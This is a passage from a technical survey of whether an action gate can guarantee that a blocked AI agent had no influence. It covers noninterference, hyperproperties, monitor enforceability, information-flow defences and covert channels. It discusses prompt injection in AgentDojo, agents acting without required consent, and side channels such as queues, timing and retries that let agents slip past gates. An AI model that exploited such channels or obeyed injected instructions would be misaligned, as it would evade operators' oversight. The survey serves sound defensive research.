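Researchers rely heavily on the final state to grade agents because this lets an agent take the steps toward a goal in any order. AppWorld runs hand-written checks on the final database and also checks for collateral damage, meaning changes the task did not call for, such as deleting a message when the agent only had to send one.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) apply a strict version of this check to 224 tasks on replicas of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They compare the database tables before and after each run to find added, deleted and modified rows. Every difference must either match something the task required or involve only a field they have chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If there is any other change, the agent fails the task. Each run has its own fresh environment,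 so the agent is the only source of changes and the starting state is a reasonable baseline.

In their replicas, Pysklo and colleagues do not model notifications, analytics or caching, which they consider irrelevant to grading. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can do office work, but a poor choice for showing that it had no effects, because a notification is often the part of an action that people notice. An agent could post a message and then delete it, and the table might look unchanged even though ten colleagues had seen the message on their phones.

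Graders that check only particular requirements miss more than those that compare the whole database. Liu and Lu found four replayed runs in which the database held different data from the original, including different users' details and text messages, while AppWorld's verdict and its counts of passed and failed tests were the same. AppWorld's checks cover only what the task specifies, so the verdicts were not wrong. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the whole final database with a correct version in each of its 507 cases, which also catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. It adds other checks for requirements that can't be judged from the database.

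The program that reads the state can be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that computed the correct answer by resetting the database and running a reference solution in it, but never restored the agent's version. Software that read the database afterwards therefore found the reference solution's result. An agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check until the researchers fixed the bug. A similar bug in a safety check could produce an empty diff regardless of what the agent had done.

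A correct final state also shows little about how the agent reached it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. In 254 (28%) of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, the agent broke a rule. In 164 of those, it acted without a required permission, such as the patient's consent to share medical records. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) with perfect scores on a different benchmark, though all of these runs came from one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

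*BABA-Bench* caught these violations by checking each action as it happened, but such checks do not cover everything the agent says. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that measures of task success cannot detect when the database is correct but the user is misinformed. For example, an agent might leave a customer's order as it should be but tell the customer the wrong return deadline. If the customer then misses the real deadline, comparing the order database before and after the conversation would not show why.

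## What would it mean for a blocked agent to have had no influence?

Claim 3 is that no observer of the system could learn anything from the agent. Testing it requires comparing what an observer saw with what the same observer would have seen if the agent had made no proposals. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) formalized this comparison as noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*.

### The 1982 definition

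Goguen and Meseguer treat a computer as a machine that changes state when users send it commands. The machine is deterministic, so the same commands in the same order always lead to the same state. A user can be a person or a program, which means that the agent can be one user and the observer another. In slightly simplified notation, the agent does not interfere with an observer o if

view(w, o) = view(purge(w), o) for every input sequence w

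- w is a finite list of inputs in order. Each entry records who sent the input and what the command was.
- purge(w) is the same list without the agent's inputs. Everybody else's inputs stay, in the same order.
- view(w, o) is the output that o receives after the machine has started in its initial state, s₀, and worked through w.

Suppose a colleague saves a report, the agent asks to delete it, and the colleague then asks for a list of files. The sequence w contains all three inputs, and purge(w) contains only the colleague's two. If the gate refuses the deletion and the report appears in the list with or without the agent's request, the equation holds for this w. It must also hold for every other sequence the machine could receive, so a record of one run cannot establish it.

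Because the definition applies to every input sequence w, it also covers files that appear and disappear between two snapshots, which a state diff misses. One possible w ends while such a file exists, and an observer of files would see a difference after that sequence.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition leaves out whatever users learn outside the system, such as in conversation. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on their work, notes that the definition also implicitly assumes the initial state contains no sensitive information. A similar problem arises with agents. If an agent installed a script last week and the analysis starts today, the script is part of the initial state, s₀. Deleting today's inputs does not remove the script, so its effects appear on both sides of the equation and cancel out.

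### A gate that refuses everything

In a toy system, a gate refuses every proposal and adds one entry to a queue each time for later review. The state has two parts, the files f and the queue length q. When the agent proposes anything, f stays the same and q becomes q + 1. Nobody else changes the queue.

The agent does not interfere with an observer who sees only the files, because its inputs never alter f. A monitoring program that sees only the queue length reads 3 after three proposals and would have read 0 without them, so the agent interferes with the monitor. Anyone who says that a blocked agent had no influence therefore has to specify the observer.

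The result for the files also depends on what else the machine does. Suppose a clean-up program deletes temporary files whenever the queue reaches 100 entries. A hundred refusals now change the files. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves that noninterference follows from three conditions on single steps:

- States that look the same to an observer give that observer the same outputs.
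- An input from the agent leaves everything the observer can see as it was.
- If two states look the same to the observer, they still look the same after the machine processes the same input in each.

The clean-up program breaks the last condition, because two states with the same files but different queues can lead to different files.

A person who reads the queue is harder to handle. If an administrator edits a file after seeing the refusals, the edit is an input in w, and it remains in purge(w) because the purge deletes only the agent's inputs. The files therefore match and the equation holds, even though the administrator would not have made the edit without the agent. To avoid this mistake, an analyst has to treat everyone whose later actions could matter as an observer. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users invisible if it does not interfere with anybody outside the group. An invisible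 agent could still read files, but nobody else could tell that it was there. The agent behind the toy gate is not invisible, because the monitor can count its proposals.

Most gates permit some actions, and Goguen and Meseguer give a conditional version of the definition that suits such gates. Under one policy they describe, a user who lacks permission for a command cannot interfere with anybody by using it. To check this, an analyst deletes only the commands that the user had no permission for at the time. For an action gate, that means deleting the refused proposals and keeping the approved ones. In the simplest such machine, a command without permission leaves the state exactly as it was. The toy gate and a server under *OpenPort Protocol* differ from that machine because both store something new with each refusal.

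Researchers who study agents often choose a narrower observer. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, represents a blocked action as a step with no external effect. Ray states that this leaves out the time a block takes, whether anyone can see it, and any retries, memory updates or counters that result from it. The simplification is reasonable for studying which policies a gate can enforce, but it removes the toy gate's queue from the model. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A separate program checks fresh screenshots to confirm that protected fields still display the same values. The paper calls this "non-interference", although the observer sees only a few fields on a screen.

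In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found four distinct kinds of specification called noninterference, even among systems whose developers had published formal proofs. One of them, nonleakage, requires that if the same inputs are run from two starting states that look alike to the observer, the final states also look alike to the observer. It protects the data a program holds but does not hide that the program acted. The toy gate satisfies nonleakage for the monitor because three proposals add three entries from either starting state, but it fails the 1982 definition for the same monitor.

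### Keeping secrets and preventing influence

Security engineers have mostly used noninterference to keep secrets. In Goguen and Meseguer's main example, users have clearances such as "unclassified", "secret" and "top secret", and those with a higher clearance must not interfere with those below them. The purge deletes the high-clearance users' inputs. If a low-clearance observer sees the same outputs with or without those inputs, the observer has learned nothing about what the high-clearance users were doing.

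For a blocked agent, the purge deletes the agent's inputs, and the observer is anyone whose files, services or decisions the agent might affect. The formula is the same as in the secrecy version, but it now protects the observer from the people or programs whose inputs the purge deletes, instead of protecting them from the observer. Computer scientists call this second use integrity. Goguen and Meseguer's first example already allows this use. If the commands that create, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use those commands to change what the user reads from the file.

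*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government guide to unintended communication paths, describes how a failure of integrity could cost money. A trusted employee runs an accounts-payable program that prints names on signed cheques. Malicious code hidden in the program opens a covert channel to an untrusted user's program. That user can then make the accounts program print cheques for questionable reasons, even if no secret leaves the accounts department.

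How serious a channel is depends on which reading of "no influence" we choose. A queue length may reveal very little, so an analyst who cares only about secrets might reasonably ignore it. But if a full queue stops other people's requests, the agent can do harm without conveying any message. A detailed log of refused proposals is the opposite case. Operators want it to influence its readers, but it may contain confidential text.

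In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) apply the integrity reading to a gate that runs an agent's tool call only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the call respects an agreed contract. This guarantee would not hold if the agent could tamper with a tool after the gate had started it. They therefore compare each tool's run with a reference execution, in which the tool has the same input but none of the agent's processes is running. They assume that the agent can act only through requests that the gate selects, and that the tool receives nothing from the agent except its original input. Under these assumptions, the tool could also reach, in a reference execution, any state it can reach with the agent present. This rules out interference with a running tool, but the agent can still influence which tools run because it chooses the requests.

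### Chance, timing and runs that never end

Real systems include randomness, so two runs can differ even when the agent did nothing. The usual extension of the definition replaces equal outputs with equal probabilities:

Pr[view(w, o) = v] = Pr[view(purge(w), o) = v] for every input sequence w and every possible view v

Here a view should include everything the observer sees during the run, because two outputs can each have the right probability on its own but still occur together too often.

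An approximate version allows a small difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define one in *PACE* for agents that hold a secret. They require that, for two situations differing only in the secret, the probability distributions of everything the agent sends out be at most δ apart, however an attacker chooses the rest of the situation. If δ is 0, the distributions are equal. They use this definition as a yardstick and do not claim that their own system meets it. To measure a blocked agent's influence, an analyst would make the same comparison between runs with and without the agent's proposals.

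Ciliberto and colleagues' comparison is weaker because it considers only which states are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose a nightly backup fails on 5% of nights without an agent and on 9% of nights with one. The backup can succeed or fail in both cases, so their comparison shows no difference, even though the distance between the two probability distributions is 0.04.

Another approach is to give both runs the same random draws. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memories from tampering, assumes matched random draws and scheduling (the order in which the computer runs programs) for one of its integrity guarantees. Matching the draws makes the runs easier to compare, but matching the schedule leaves out any influence the agent has by making other programs wait.

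Matched draws can also be stricter than equal probabilities. Suppose each refused proposal uses up one number from a shared random-number generator. The next user then receives a different number than they would have without the agent, although every number is as likely as before. This counts as interference with that user if we compare matched draws, but not if we compare probabilities. Most operators would not care about this difference, but an investigator trying to reproduce a run exactly might.

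Many definitions also ignore time. The 1982 machine has no clock, so its output counts as the same whether it arrives at once or an hour later. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check. At that rate, 1,000 refused proposals would take 53 seconds, and a colleague whose request waited behind them would notice the delay. An analyst can include these delays by making arrival time part of the output. The equation is then much harder to satisfy, since almost anything that shares a processor with the agent may run slightly faster or slower because of the agent.

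Recording the order of events is a compromise between ignoring time and measuring it. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) considers an agent that is about to make a payment when its user sends the message "cancel". If an attacker delays the payment until after that message, the list of payments and the list of user messages both stay the same. Dongol therefore records payments and messages in a single sequence, without exact times, so that the delay changes their order.

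Some definitions compare only runs that finish. If an agent's proposals make a gate hang and a backup job waits for that gate forever, there is no final output to compare, so the definition is satisfied even though the agent stopped the backup. This gap is widest for services that are supposed to run indefinitely. Dongol notes that such a service has no completed run, so a property stated only for completed runs holds automatically, however badly the service behaves. Dongol closes the gap with a second version of the property that also covers infinite runs.

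### Influence only through the gate

Noninterference is the wrong requirement for a gate that people use, even with a suitable observer and treatment of chance and time. A user who asks an agent to save a summary wants a new file to appear. As soon as the gate approves that action, the agent has interfered with everyone who can see the file. The operator instead wants the agent to affect the world only through the gate.

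Rushby describes the same problem in an encryption device. Messages arrive in plain text on one side and leave for a public network on the other. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass so that the network can deliver the message. Every message comes from the plain-text side, so that side must influence the network side, and ordinary noninterference between them is impossible. But simply permitting the influence would also permit a direct connection that skips the encryption.

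Rushby's solution is to list the permitted direct influences. For an action gate, the list would be:

agent → gate, gate → world

There is no arrow from the agent to the world. Under an ordinary, transitive reading, the other two arrows would together imply one, but Rushby's policy is intransitive, so they do not. Goguen and Meseguer tried to cover such cases in 1982, but their method was incorrect, as they later recognised. In Rushby's view, Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition, published in polished form in 1987.

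Haigh and Young changed the purge to delete only the agent's inputs that have had no permitted route to the observer, instead of all the agent's inputs. With just an agent, a gate and the world, the new purge keeps a proposal if the gate acts later in the sequence, and deletes it otherwise. Suppose the agent makes proposal p₁, the gate takes an action g, and the agent then makes proposal p₂. The new purge turns (p₁, g, p₂) into (p₁, g). An observer of the world must see the same thing after both sequences, so p₂ can have no effect until the gate acts again.

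A system fails this definition if the agent can bypass the gate. For example, the agent might use a forgotten administrator key to change a file directly. In the sequence that ends just after the change, the gate does not act after the agent's input, so the purge deletes that input, and an observer of files sees a difference between the original and purged sequences. Rushby also proves that a system which restricts access to stored data satisfies the definition if it meets his formal version of the reference monitor's conditions and one further requirement. The further requirement is that the policy must contain an arrow from one party to another whenever the first can alter a storage location that the second can read. For a gate, the agent must therefore be unable to alter anything that people or programs in the outside world can read.

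Researchers have since proposed other definitions for intransitive policies, and *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) compares a range of them. Because there are several definitions, a developer who claims this property has to state which one the system meets.

Haigh and Young's definition fits a working gate because approved actions no longer count as violations. But the definition doesn't limit what the gate passes on. If the toy gate itself writes each queue entry after receiving a proposal, the monitor still sees the queue grow from 0 to 3. The system satisfies the definition anyway, because the purge keeps all three proposals. A gate that emailed the agent's full explanation to every administrator would satisfy it too. Rushby calls what the components in the middle must do "a separate problem".

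The problem is worse if several agents share a gate, because one agent may influence another through it. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of security, faced a similar difficulty with the scheduler that divides time between programs. As Nelson and colleagues explain, the seL4 policy lets the scheduler influence every program but lets no program influence the scheduler, which follows a fixed timetable. A gate cannot use this solution because it has to read the agents' proposals to judge them.

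A developer can limit what the gate passes on by comparing the agent with a well-behaved one instead of a silent one. Dongol's relative integrity takes this approach to agents that an attacker tries to mislead. The reference is an agent with the same plan that reads outside text as data but never obeys instructions in it. An agent has relative integrity if the reference could do anything the agent does under attack, given the same trusted inputs and some outside text that an attacker could have written. Suppose a user asks for payment of an invoice that contains an attacker's instruction. If the agent obeys an instruction to make a second payment to a stranger, it violates relative integrity, because the reference never pays twice. Obeying an instruction to change the payee to the stranger is not a violation, because an attacker could have produced the same payment from the reference by writing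 the stranger's name in the payee field.

Ciliberto and colleagues instead limit the result. In their example, a travel agency's agent books hotels for a family under a contract that requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 and a total cost of at most 2,000 euros. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and the gate blocks the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. The rating turns out to be 5, so the agent cannot book the hotel. If the rating had been 7, the agent could have booked it within the budget, even if a better hotel were available at the same price.

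## Can a gate, or the record of one run, establish noninterference?

Noninterference depends on a comparison between runs, but an action gate has access only to the current run, up to the current step. Its decisions and log therefore cannot establish noninterference on their own. They can contribute to a proof, but the rest of the proof has to cover every possible run of the system.

### What a monitor can enforce

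*Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, gives three example rules for a small program that reads and writes on a secret channel and a public one:

- After reading a secret input, the program writes nothing public.
- The program copies everything it writes on the public channel to the secret channel.
- The program's public output does not depend on its secret input.

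Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. Schneider's monitors watch a program's steps as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. They include reference monitors, firewalls and most protections in operating systems. An action gate usually refuses a step and lets the agent carry on, but Schneider does not consider replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one to be materially different from stopping the program. The argument goes like this:

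1. A monitor judges each run by itself, because it has no access to the other runs the program might have had. Any policy it enforces must therefore have the form "every run σ passes the test p(σ)".
2. A monitor cannot see the future. If it rejects a partial run, it has to reject every continuation too, because the program might stop before it reaches the part that would put things right.
3. If a monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.
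4. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

The rule against public output after a secret input is a safety property, and a monitor only has to track whether the program has read a secret. The copying rule fails step 2 if the copy may come later, because a program that has just written something public violates the rule briefly but may then correct the violation by making the copy. The rule that public output must not depend on secret input fails step 1.

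Schneider bases that last point on McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), which showed that a family of information-flow policies falls outside the standard theory of safety properties. Suppose a program reads the secret number 42 and then writes a public 0. The record of the run is the same whether the program always writes 0, which leaks nothing, or writes 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, which lets anyone who knows the program learn that the secret is even.

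The toy gate, which queues every refusal, has the same problem. Two machines could have this gate, with only one also having the clean-up program that deletes temporary files at 100 entries. After three refusals, both machines have the same log and the same files, but the agent can interfere with an observer of the files only on the machine with the clean-up program. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which machine it came from.

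By contrast, "no refused action runs" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a particular step of a particular run. A gate that checks every action can enforce this property.

A promise that nobody will wait forever for a backup is harder to enforce than it looks. It is not a safety property, because any wait so far might still end. Schneider notes that setting a maximum waiting time turns such a promise into a safety property. A limit of 30 seconds would do this.

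### Policies about sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave this wider class of policies a name and a theory. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, define the terms simply: a property is true or false of a single run, and a hyperproperty is true or false of a set of runs. If T is the set of all runs a system can have, then

T satisfies the property P ⇔ T ⊆ P

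T satisfies the hyperproperty H ⇔ T ∈ H

P is a set of acceptable runs, while H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all its runs. Hyperproperties also occur outside security. For example, a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second is a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

It may take two runs to see a violation of a hyperproperty. Observational determinism, one version of noninterference, requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an observer go on looking the same, so it takes a pair of runs to violate it. Clarkson and Schneider therefore imagine an observer who can reset the system and start a new run at any time. Someone who watches the toy gate's queue could let the agent make one proposal, reset the machine, and run it again without the proposal. The queue length would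 be 1 the first time and 0 the second, which disproves noninterference for that observer.

Comparing two runs is not always enough. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a secret split into k shares, where the system must never output all k shares across its runs. If k is 3 and three runs each output a different share, an auditor who compares the runs two at a time misses the violation.

Under some definitions of noninterference, no finite number of runs is enough to prove a violation. Several definitions for systems with unpredictable behaviour require that, whenever certain runs are possible, another run that matches them must also be possible. An investigator who hasn't found the matching run cannot conclude that it doesn't exist. Clarkson and Schneider show that any finite set of partial runs is consistent with a policy of this kind.

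Clarkson and Schneider's work also implies that a gate can break some hyperproperties by forbidding runs. It can never break a safety property this way, because the remaining runs are as acceptable as before. They describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the runs in which it chooses 0 or 1 without using the secret leaves a system that always outputs the secret.

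A gate removes possible runs too. Suppose a status page shows "busy" or "idle" at random, and an operator adds a rule that blocks "idle" while an agent has a proposal waiting. Although the rule only blocks an output, a visitor who sees "idle" can now tell that no proposal is waiting.

### Ray's theorem about gates

Ray's Theorem 1 adapts Schneider's result to agents, whose actions may be irreversible and may contain data such as names and amounts. A gate enforces a policy, in Ray's sense, if it never lets a violation through and never blocks or alters anything in a run that would have complied. The theorem states that a deterministic gate can enforce a policy that permits at least one run if and only if

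- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory is enough to recognise every history of actions that is still acceptable.

The memory consists of a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of places to store data, and counters, including one for each key such as a recipient. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies:

- It never emails personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
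- It never transfers more than a total of c to any recipient in one day.
- It sends nothing more after the user revokes its access.

To enforce the spending cap, the gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and takes the day from a trusted clock. It allows a transfer of v to recipient k on day w only if spent(k, w) + v ≤ c. To enforce the revocation policy, it has to remember one fact. The email policy depends on whether a text contains personal information, which in practice only a fallible classifier can answer. Theorem 1 assumes the gate receives the correct answer.

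The email policy restricts the content of individual emails, not information flow in general. It permits a message that contains no personal information even if the agent's decision to send it depended on such information.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce any policy that meets the two conditions by having the gate track the history and refuse any action that would make the history unacceptable. The proof in the other direction starts from the assumption that a gate could enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some endless run would then be forbidden even though every finite beginning of it could still turn into an acceptable run. The gate must not block any of those beginnings, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

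"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a policy of this sort. A monitor that can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives can enforce it, but a gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot, because it can't recall a payment it has allowed and must not block one that would have been confirmed.

Theorem 1 cannot show that a refusal has no effects, because the theorem assumes this. Ray treats blocked actions as "no-ops", steps with no external effect, and deletes them from the history before checking it against the policy. A run of 100 refusals and a run with no proposals therefore have the same empty history. The theorem does not cover delays, visibility, memory changes, retries or the toy gate's queue. Ray uses a different model when a block changes what the agent proposes next.

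### Enforcing a stricter rule

Schneider's result doesn't rule out monitors that prevent information flow. As Schneider points out in a footnote, a monitor can enforce a stricter policy that implies the absence of such flow. The Aarhus rule against public output after a secret input works this way. All public output comes before the program has read any secret, so it is the same whatever the secrets are, at least if we ignore timing. The monitor also stops a program that reads a secret and then prints a harmless greeting. In Schneider's extreme case, the policy prevents leaks by forbidding every run, so no program can do any work.

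The equivalent rule for a blocked agent would bar any component that has received something from the agent from writing anything the observer can read. The rule would also cover the gate, so the gate could not send the observer an alert or a log entry about a refusal. An operator who wants to read the refusals therefore cannot be the observer this rule protects.

A stricter rule helps only if someone has proved that it implies noninterference for the system in question. The proof must cover all runs and include the gate's own code. The gate can then enforce the rule, and its log can help show that it did so in a particular run. Without the proof, the log is as ambiguous as the toy gate's.

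A monitor can be less strict if it knows the program's code. *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring* (Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues) compares two short programs. The first sets a variable to 1 if a secret condition is true and otherwise does nothing. The second does nothing in either case. When the condition is false, both execute the same commands, but only the first can leak the secret.

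Their monitor therefore examines the branch that the program did not take. If the choice of branch depended on a secret, the monitor marks every variable that the other branch could have changed. When the program tries to output a marked value, the monitor substitutes a default value, and it suppresses any output whose occurrence depends on a secret. Le Guernic and colleagues prove that this enforces noninterference, but their proof does not cover timing or programs that never finish.

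This does not contradict Schneider, whose monitors observe only the steps a program executes. It is hard to apply to a language model, because a model has no readable branches that show what it would have proposed in other circumstances. But developers can apply it to programs that a model writes.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does something similar with whole plans. Its planning model writes a complete plan, including branches and loops, before any tool runs. The system then checks how secret or untrusted data could move through the plan and rejects the plan if any flow breaks the policy. The planner never learns the result of the check or sees what the tools return, so a refusal cannot influence a second attempt at the same request.

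Girrens and Wang tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. With the checks on, none of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of ordinary tasks, down from 53%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. The design also does not cover side channels below the trusted computing base, such as those in hardware.

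### Checking every run at once

A verifier can prove noninterference without observing any runs. One method, self-composition, combines two copies of a system into one larger system, so a statement about pairs of runs becomes a statement about single runs of the larger system.

The toy gate is simple enough to work through. Its state consists of the files f and the queue length q, so the state of the two copies together is (f₁, q₁, f₂, q₂). Both copies start in the same state. Copy 1 receives every input, and copy 2 receives every input except the agent's. The aim is to show that f₁ = f₂ at all times:

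1. At the start, f₁ = f₂ because the copies are identical.
2. When the agent makes a proposal, q₁ becomes q₁ + 1 and nothing else changes, so f₁ = f₂ still holds.
3. When anybody else sends an input, both copies process it. The new files depend only on the old files and the input, so equal files stay equal.

By induction, f₁ = f₂ after any sequence of inputs, so the agent does not interfere with an observer of the files. With the clean-up program installed, step 3 fails because if q₁ is 100 and q₂ is 0, copy 1 deletes its temporary files and copy 2 keeps them. A verifier would find this problem even if no agent had ever made 100 proposals.

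Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version. If k runs are always enough to expose a violation of a safety hyperproperty, a system has that hyperproperty exactly when k copies running together have a corresponding safety property. The method takes a lot of computation because the number of states multiplies with each copy. If a gate has a million possible states, two copies have a trillion possible pairs.

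Lamport and Schneider extend self-composition to policies that require a matching run to exist. They work in TLA+, a language used in industry to specify and check designs, and show how to prove observational determinism for a model of PharOS, a commercial system. They note that TLA+ is most useful for high-level designs, and that code implementing a design may not preserve its hyperproperties. A developer who has verified a gate's design this way therefore still has to show that the code preserves the verified property.

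Secure multi-execution enforces noninterference by running a program once for each level of secrecy. The public copy receives dummy values in place of secrets, and the system keeps only its public output. The secret copy receives all the inputs, but the system discards its public output. The public output that remains cannot depend on a secret, because the copy that produced it never received one.

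An operator could apply this to an agent by running two copies of the surrounding system, one with the agent and one without, and showing the observer only the copy without it. This resembles running an agent in an isolated copy and discarding the changes. It takes about twice as much computing, and the observer never benefits from anything the agent does. If the two copies share a processor, the agent could still slow down the copy that the observer sees.

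### What information-flow systems for agents guarantee

Several groups have built systems that label an agent's data, for example as "secret" or "untrusted", and track those labels as the agent works. The theorems about these systems cover all runs, so they are much stronger evidence than a log, but they tend to leave out refusals.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. LLMbda labels as untrusted any value computed from untrusted data and any reply from a model that has read such data. A tool can check the labels before it acts. Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run. They checked the proof in Lean and also proved that the language's interpreter matches the definitions.

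Their theorem is probabilistic because a model's replies are random. It is also termination-insensitive, which means that untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes. Let μ(v) and ν(v) be the probabilities that a run ends with the observer seeing v, in two situations that differ only in things the observer is not supposed to learn about. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the run never finishes. The theorem guarantees that the two are compatible, which is equivalent to

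Σ max(μ(v), ν(v)) ≤ 1, summed over every possible view v

Suppose a backup reports success in 90% of runs without an agent and never finishes in the other 10%. With an agent, it reports success in 60% and never finishes in 40%. The sum is 0.9, so this definition allows the agent's influence. If the agent instead made the backup report success in 60% of runs and failure in 30%, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the definition would rule out the influence.

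Garby and colleagues also limit the distance between the two distributions to the average of the two chances of not finishing. If both chances are at most 1%, the distance is at most 0.01, and if every run finishes, the distributions are identical.

This exception matters for a blocked agent because a failed policy check in LLMbda leaves the program stuck. A stuck run has no final result, so under the theorem it counts as a run that never finishes. Untrusted data may therefore influence whether a check fails, and anyone who can see the failure may learn from it.

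Garby and colleagues criticise CaMeL, an earlier defence against hidden instructions, for checking policies inside a retry loop that does not track labels. Each blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, but every retry can reveal another, so the total is not limited to one bit.

The LLMbda theorem has other limits. It compares final results but not how long they take, and it assumes that all data sources are part of the program. A program can also "endorse" an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted from then on. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded in a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and both relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

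FIDES keeps a label for everything its planning model has read and checks each tool call against it. As Garby and colleagues describe it, its noninterference theorem covers one fixed agent loop, though the tools can vary. Its guarantee about secrets is weaker, because it covers secrets the agent copies but not those that affect which branch a program takes. It also treats the model as deterministic. An optional exception lets through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, but it was off in the FIDES evaluation. Garby and colleagues find these choices defensible but object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value that got through was an intended exception or a leak.

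In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it may have. A type checker rejects ill-typed programs before they run. They prove that any guarantee the language gives for all well-typed programs still holds when those programs call an agent. They state the result for sets of runs, so it can cover hyperproperties as well as ordinary properties.

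In the proof, however, a run consists only of tool calls with an observable side effect, and the model is a fixed function with no randomness. When the type checker rejects a program, the model receives the error message and tries again. Neither the rejection nor the retry counts as part of the run, so the theorem does not rule out that they had an influence.

### Testing with pairs of runs

Most operators will not have a proof for their whole system, but they can test it. Like Clarkson and Schneider's observer, a tester can reset the system and run it again:

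1. Choose an observer and decide what to record of that observer's view, such as files, messages or arrival times.
2. Draw a starting state and a sequence of inputs from everybody except the agent.
3. Run the system with the agent making proposals and the gate refusing them.
4. Reset the system and run it again with the same starting state, inputs and random draws, but without the proposals.
5. Compare the two records, then repeat with new, independently drawn inputs.

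If the tester has matched everything else, one difference is enough to disprove noninterference for that observer. Finding no differences is weaker evidence. Suppose the records would differ in a fraction p of pairs drawn this way. The chance of seeing no difference in 300 independent pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. A tester who finds no difference in 300 pairs can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs. At a rate of 1%, an agent that runs 1,000 times a day could still affect what the observer sees in about ten runs a day.

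The pairs have to be independent. Garby and colleagues ran each combination of task and attack three times with each model. In one category, an agent resisted all 141 attacks. Because these were three repetitions of 47 combinations, the researchers counted 47 and reported a resistance rate of at least 92.4%. If they had treated all 141 runs as independent, the same formula would have given 97.3%.

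The limit of 1% also applies only to inputs like the ones tested. If the agent makes three proposals in every test, the toy gate with the clean-up program will pass all 300 pairs for an observer of the files, but it will fail the first time an agent makes 100. An agent trying to have an influence, or an attacker who controls it, will not choose its proposals the way the tester did.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of inputs can matter. On a set of AgentDojo's office-messaging tasks, every model they tried resisted all 105 attacks even with the information-flow policies turned off, so these tests could not show whether the policies added protection. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by making the agent obey any hidden instruction it read. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

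The result also holds only for the chosen observer, so a test that compares files will miss a delay.

Random variation makes testing harder, as it did in Liu and Lu's replays of AppWorld runs. A tester who cannot match the random draws needs control pairs, in which neither run includes the agent, to find out how often the records differ anyway. The tester must then determine whether the agent changes the probabilities, and small changes take many runs to detect. For the nightly backup whose failure rate rises from 5% to 9% with an agent, a tester would need about 640 nights with the agent and 640 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

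## Which unintended channels stay open when every action is refused?

A tester who compares runs with and without an agent has to decide what to record, and will miss any channel that nobody has thought of. Engineers have been trying to list such channels since Lampson (1973) raised a question about borrowed programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A customer wants to run someone else's program, which Lampson calls the service, on confidential data, as a company does today when it prepares its accounts with another firm's software. The operating system can stop the service from opening files it has no right to, but the customer has to give it the input, and the service may pass that input on to its owner. Confining the service means making sure it cannot send information to anyone except the customer. A leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike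 a miscalculation, which produces wrong answers.

Lampson gives seven examples of leaks and sorts them into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels use something that the operating system keeps, such as a file, a message or a lock that stops two programs from using a file at once. Five of the seven examples are of this kind.
- Legitimate channels are supposed to carry information, but the service can put extra information into them. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, because the owner receives a copy. Restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but not to zero.
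- Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. A service that computes heavily affects the performance of the whole machine, and another program running at the same time can notice. This channel may be very slow, but it can carry information reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

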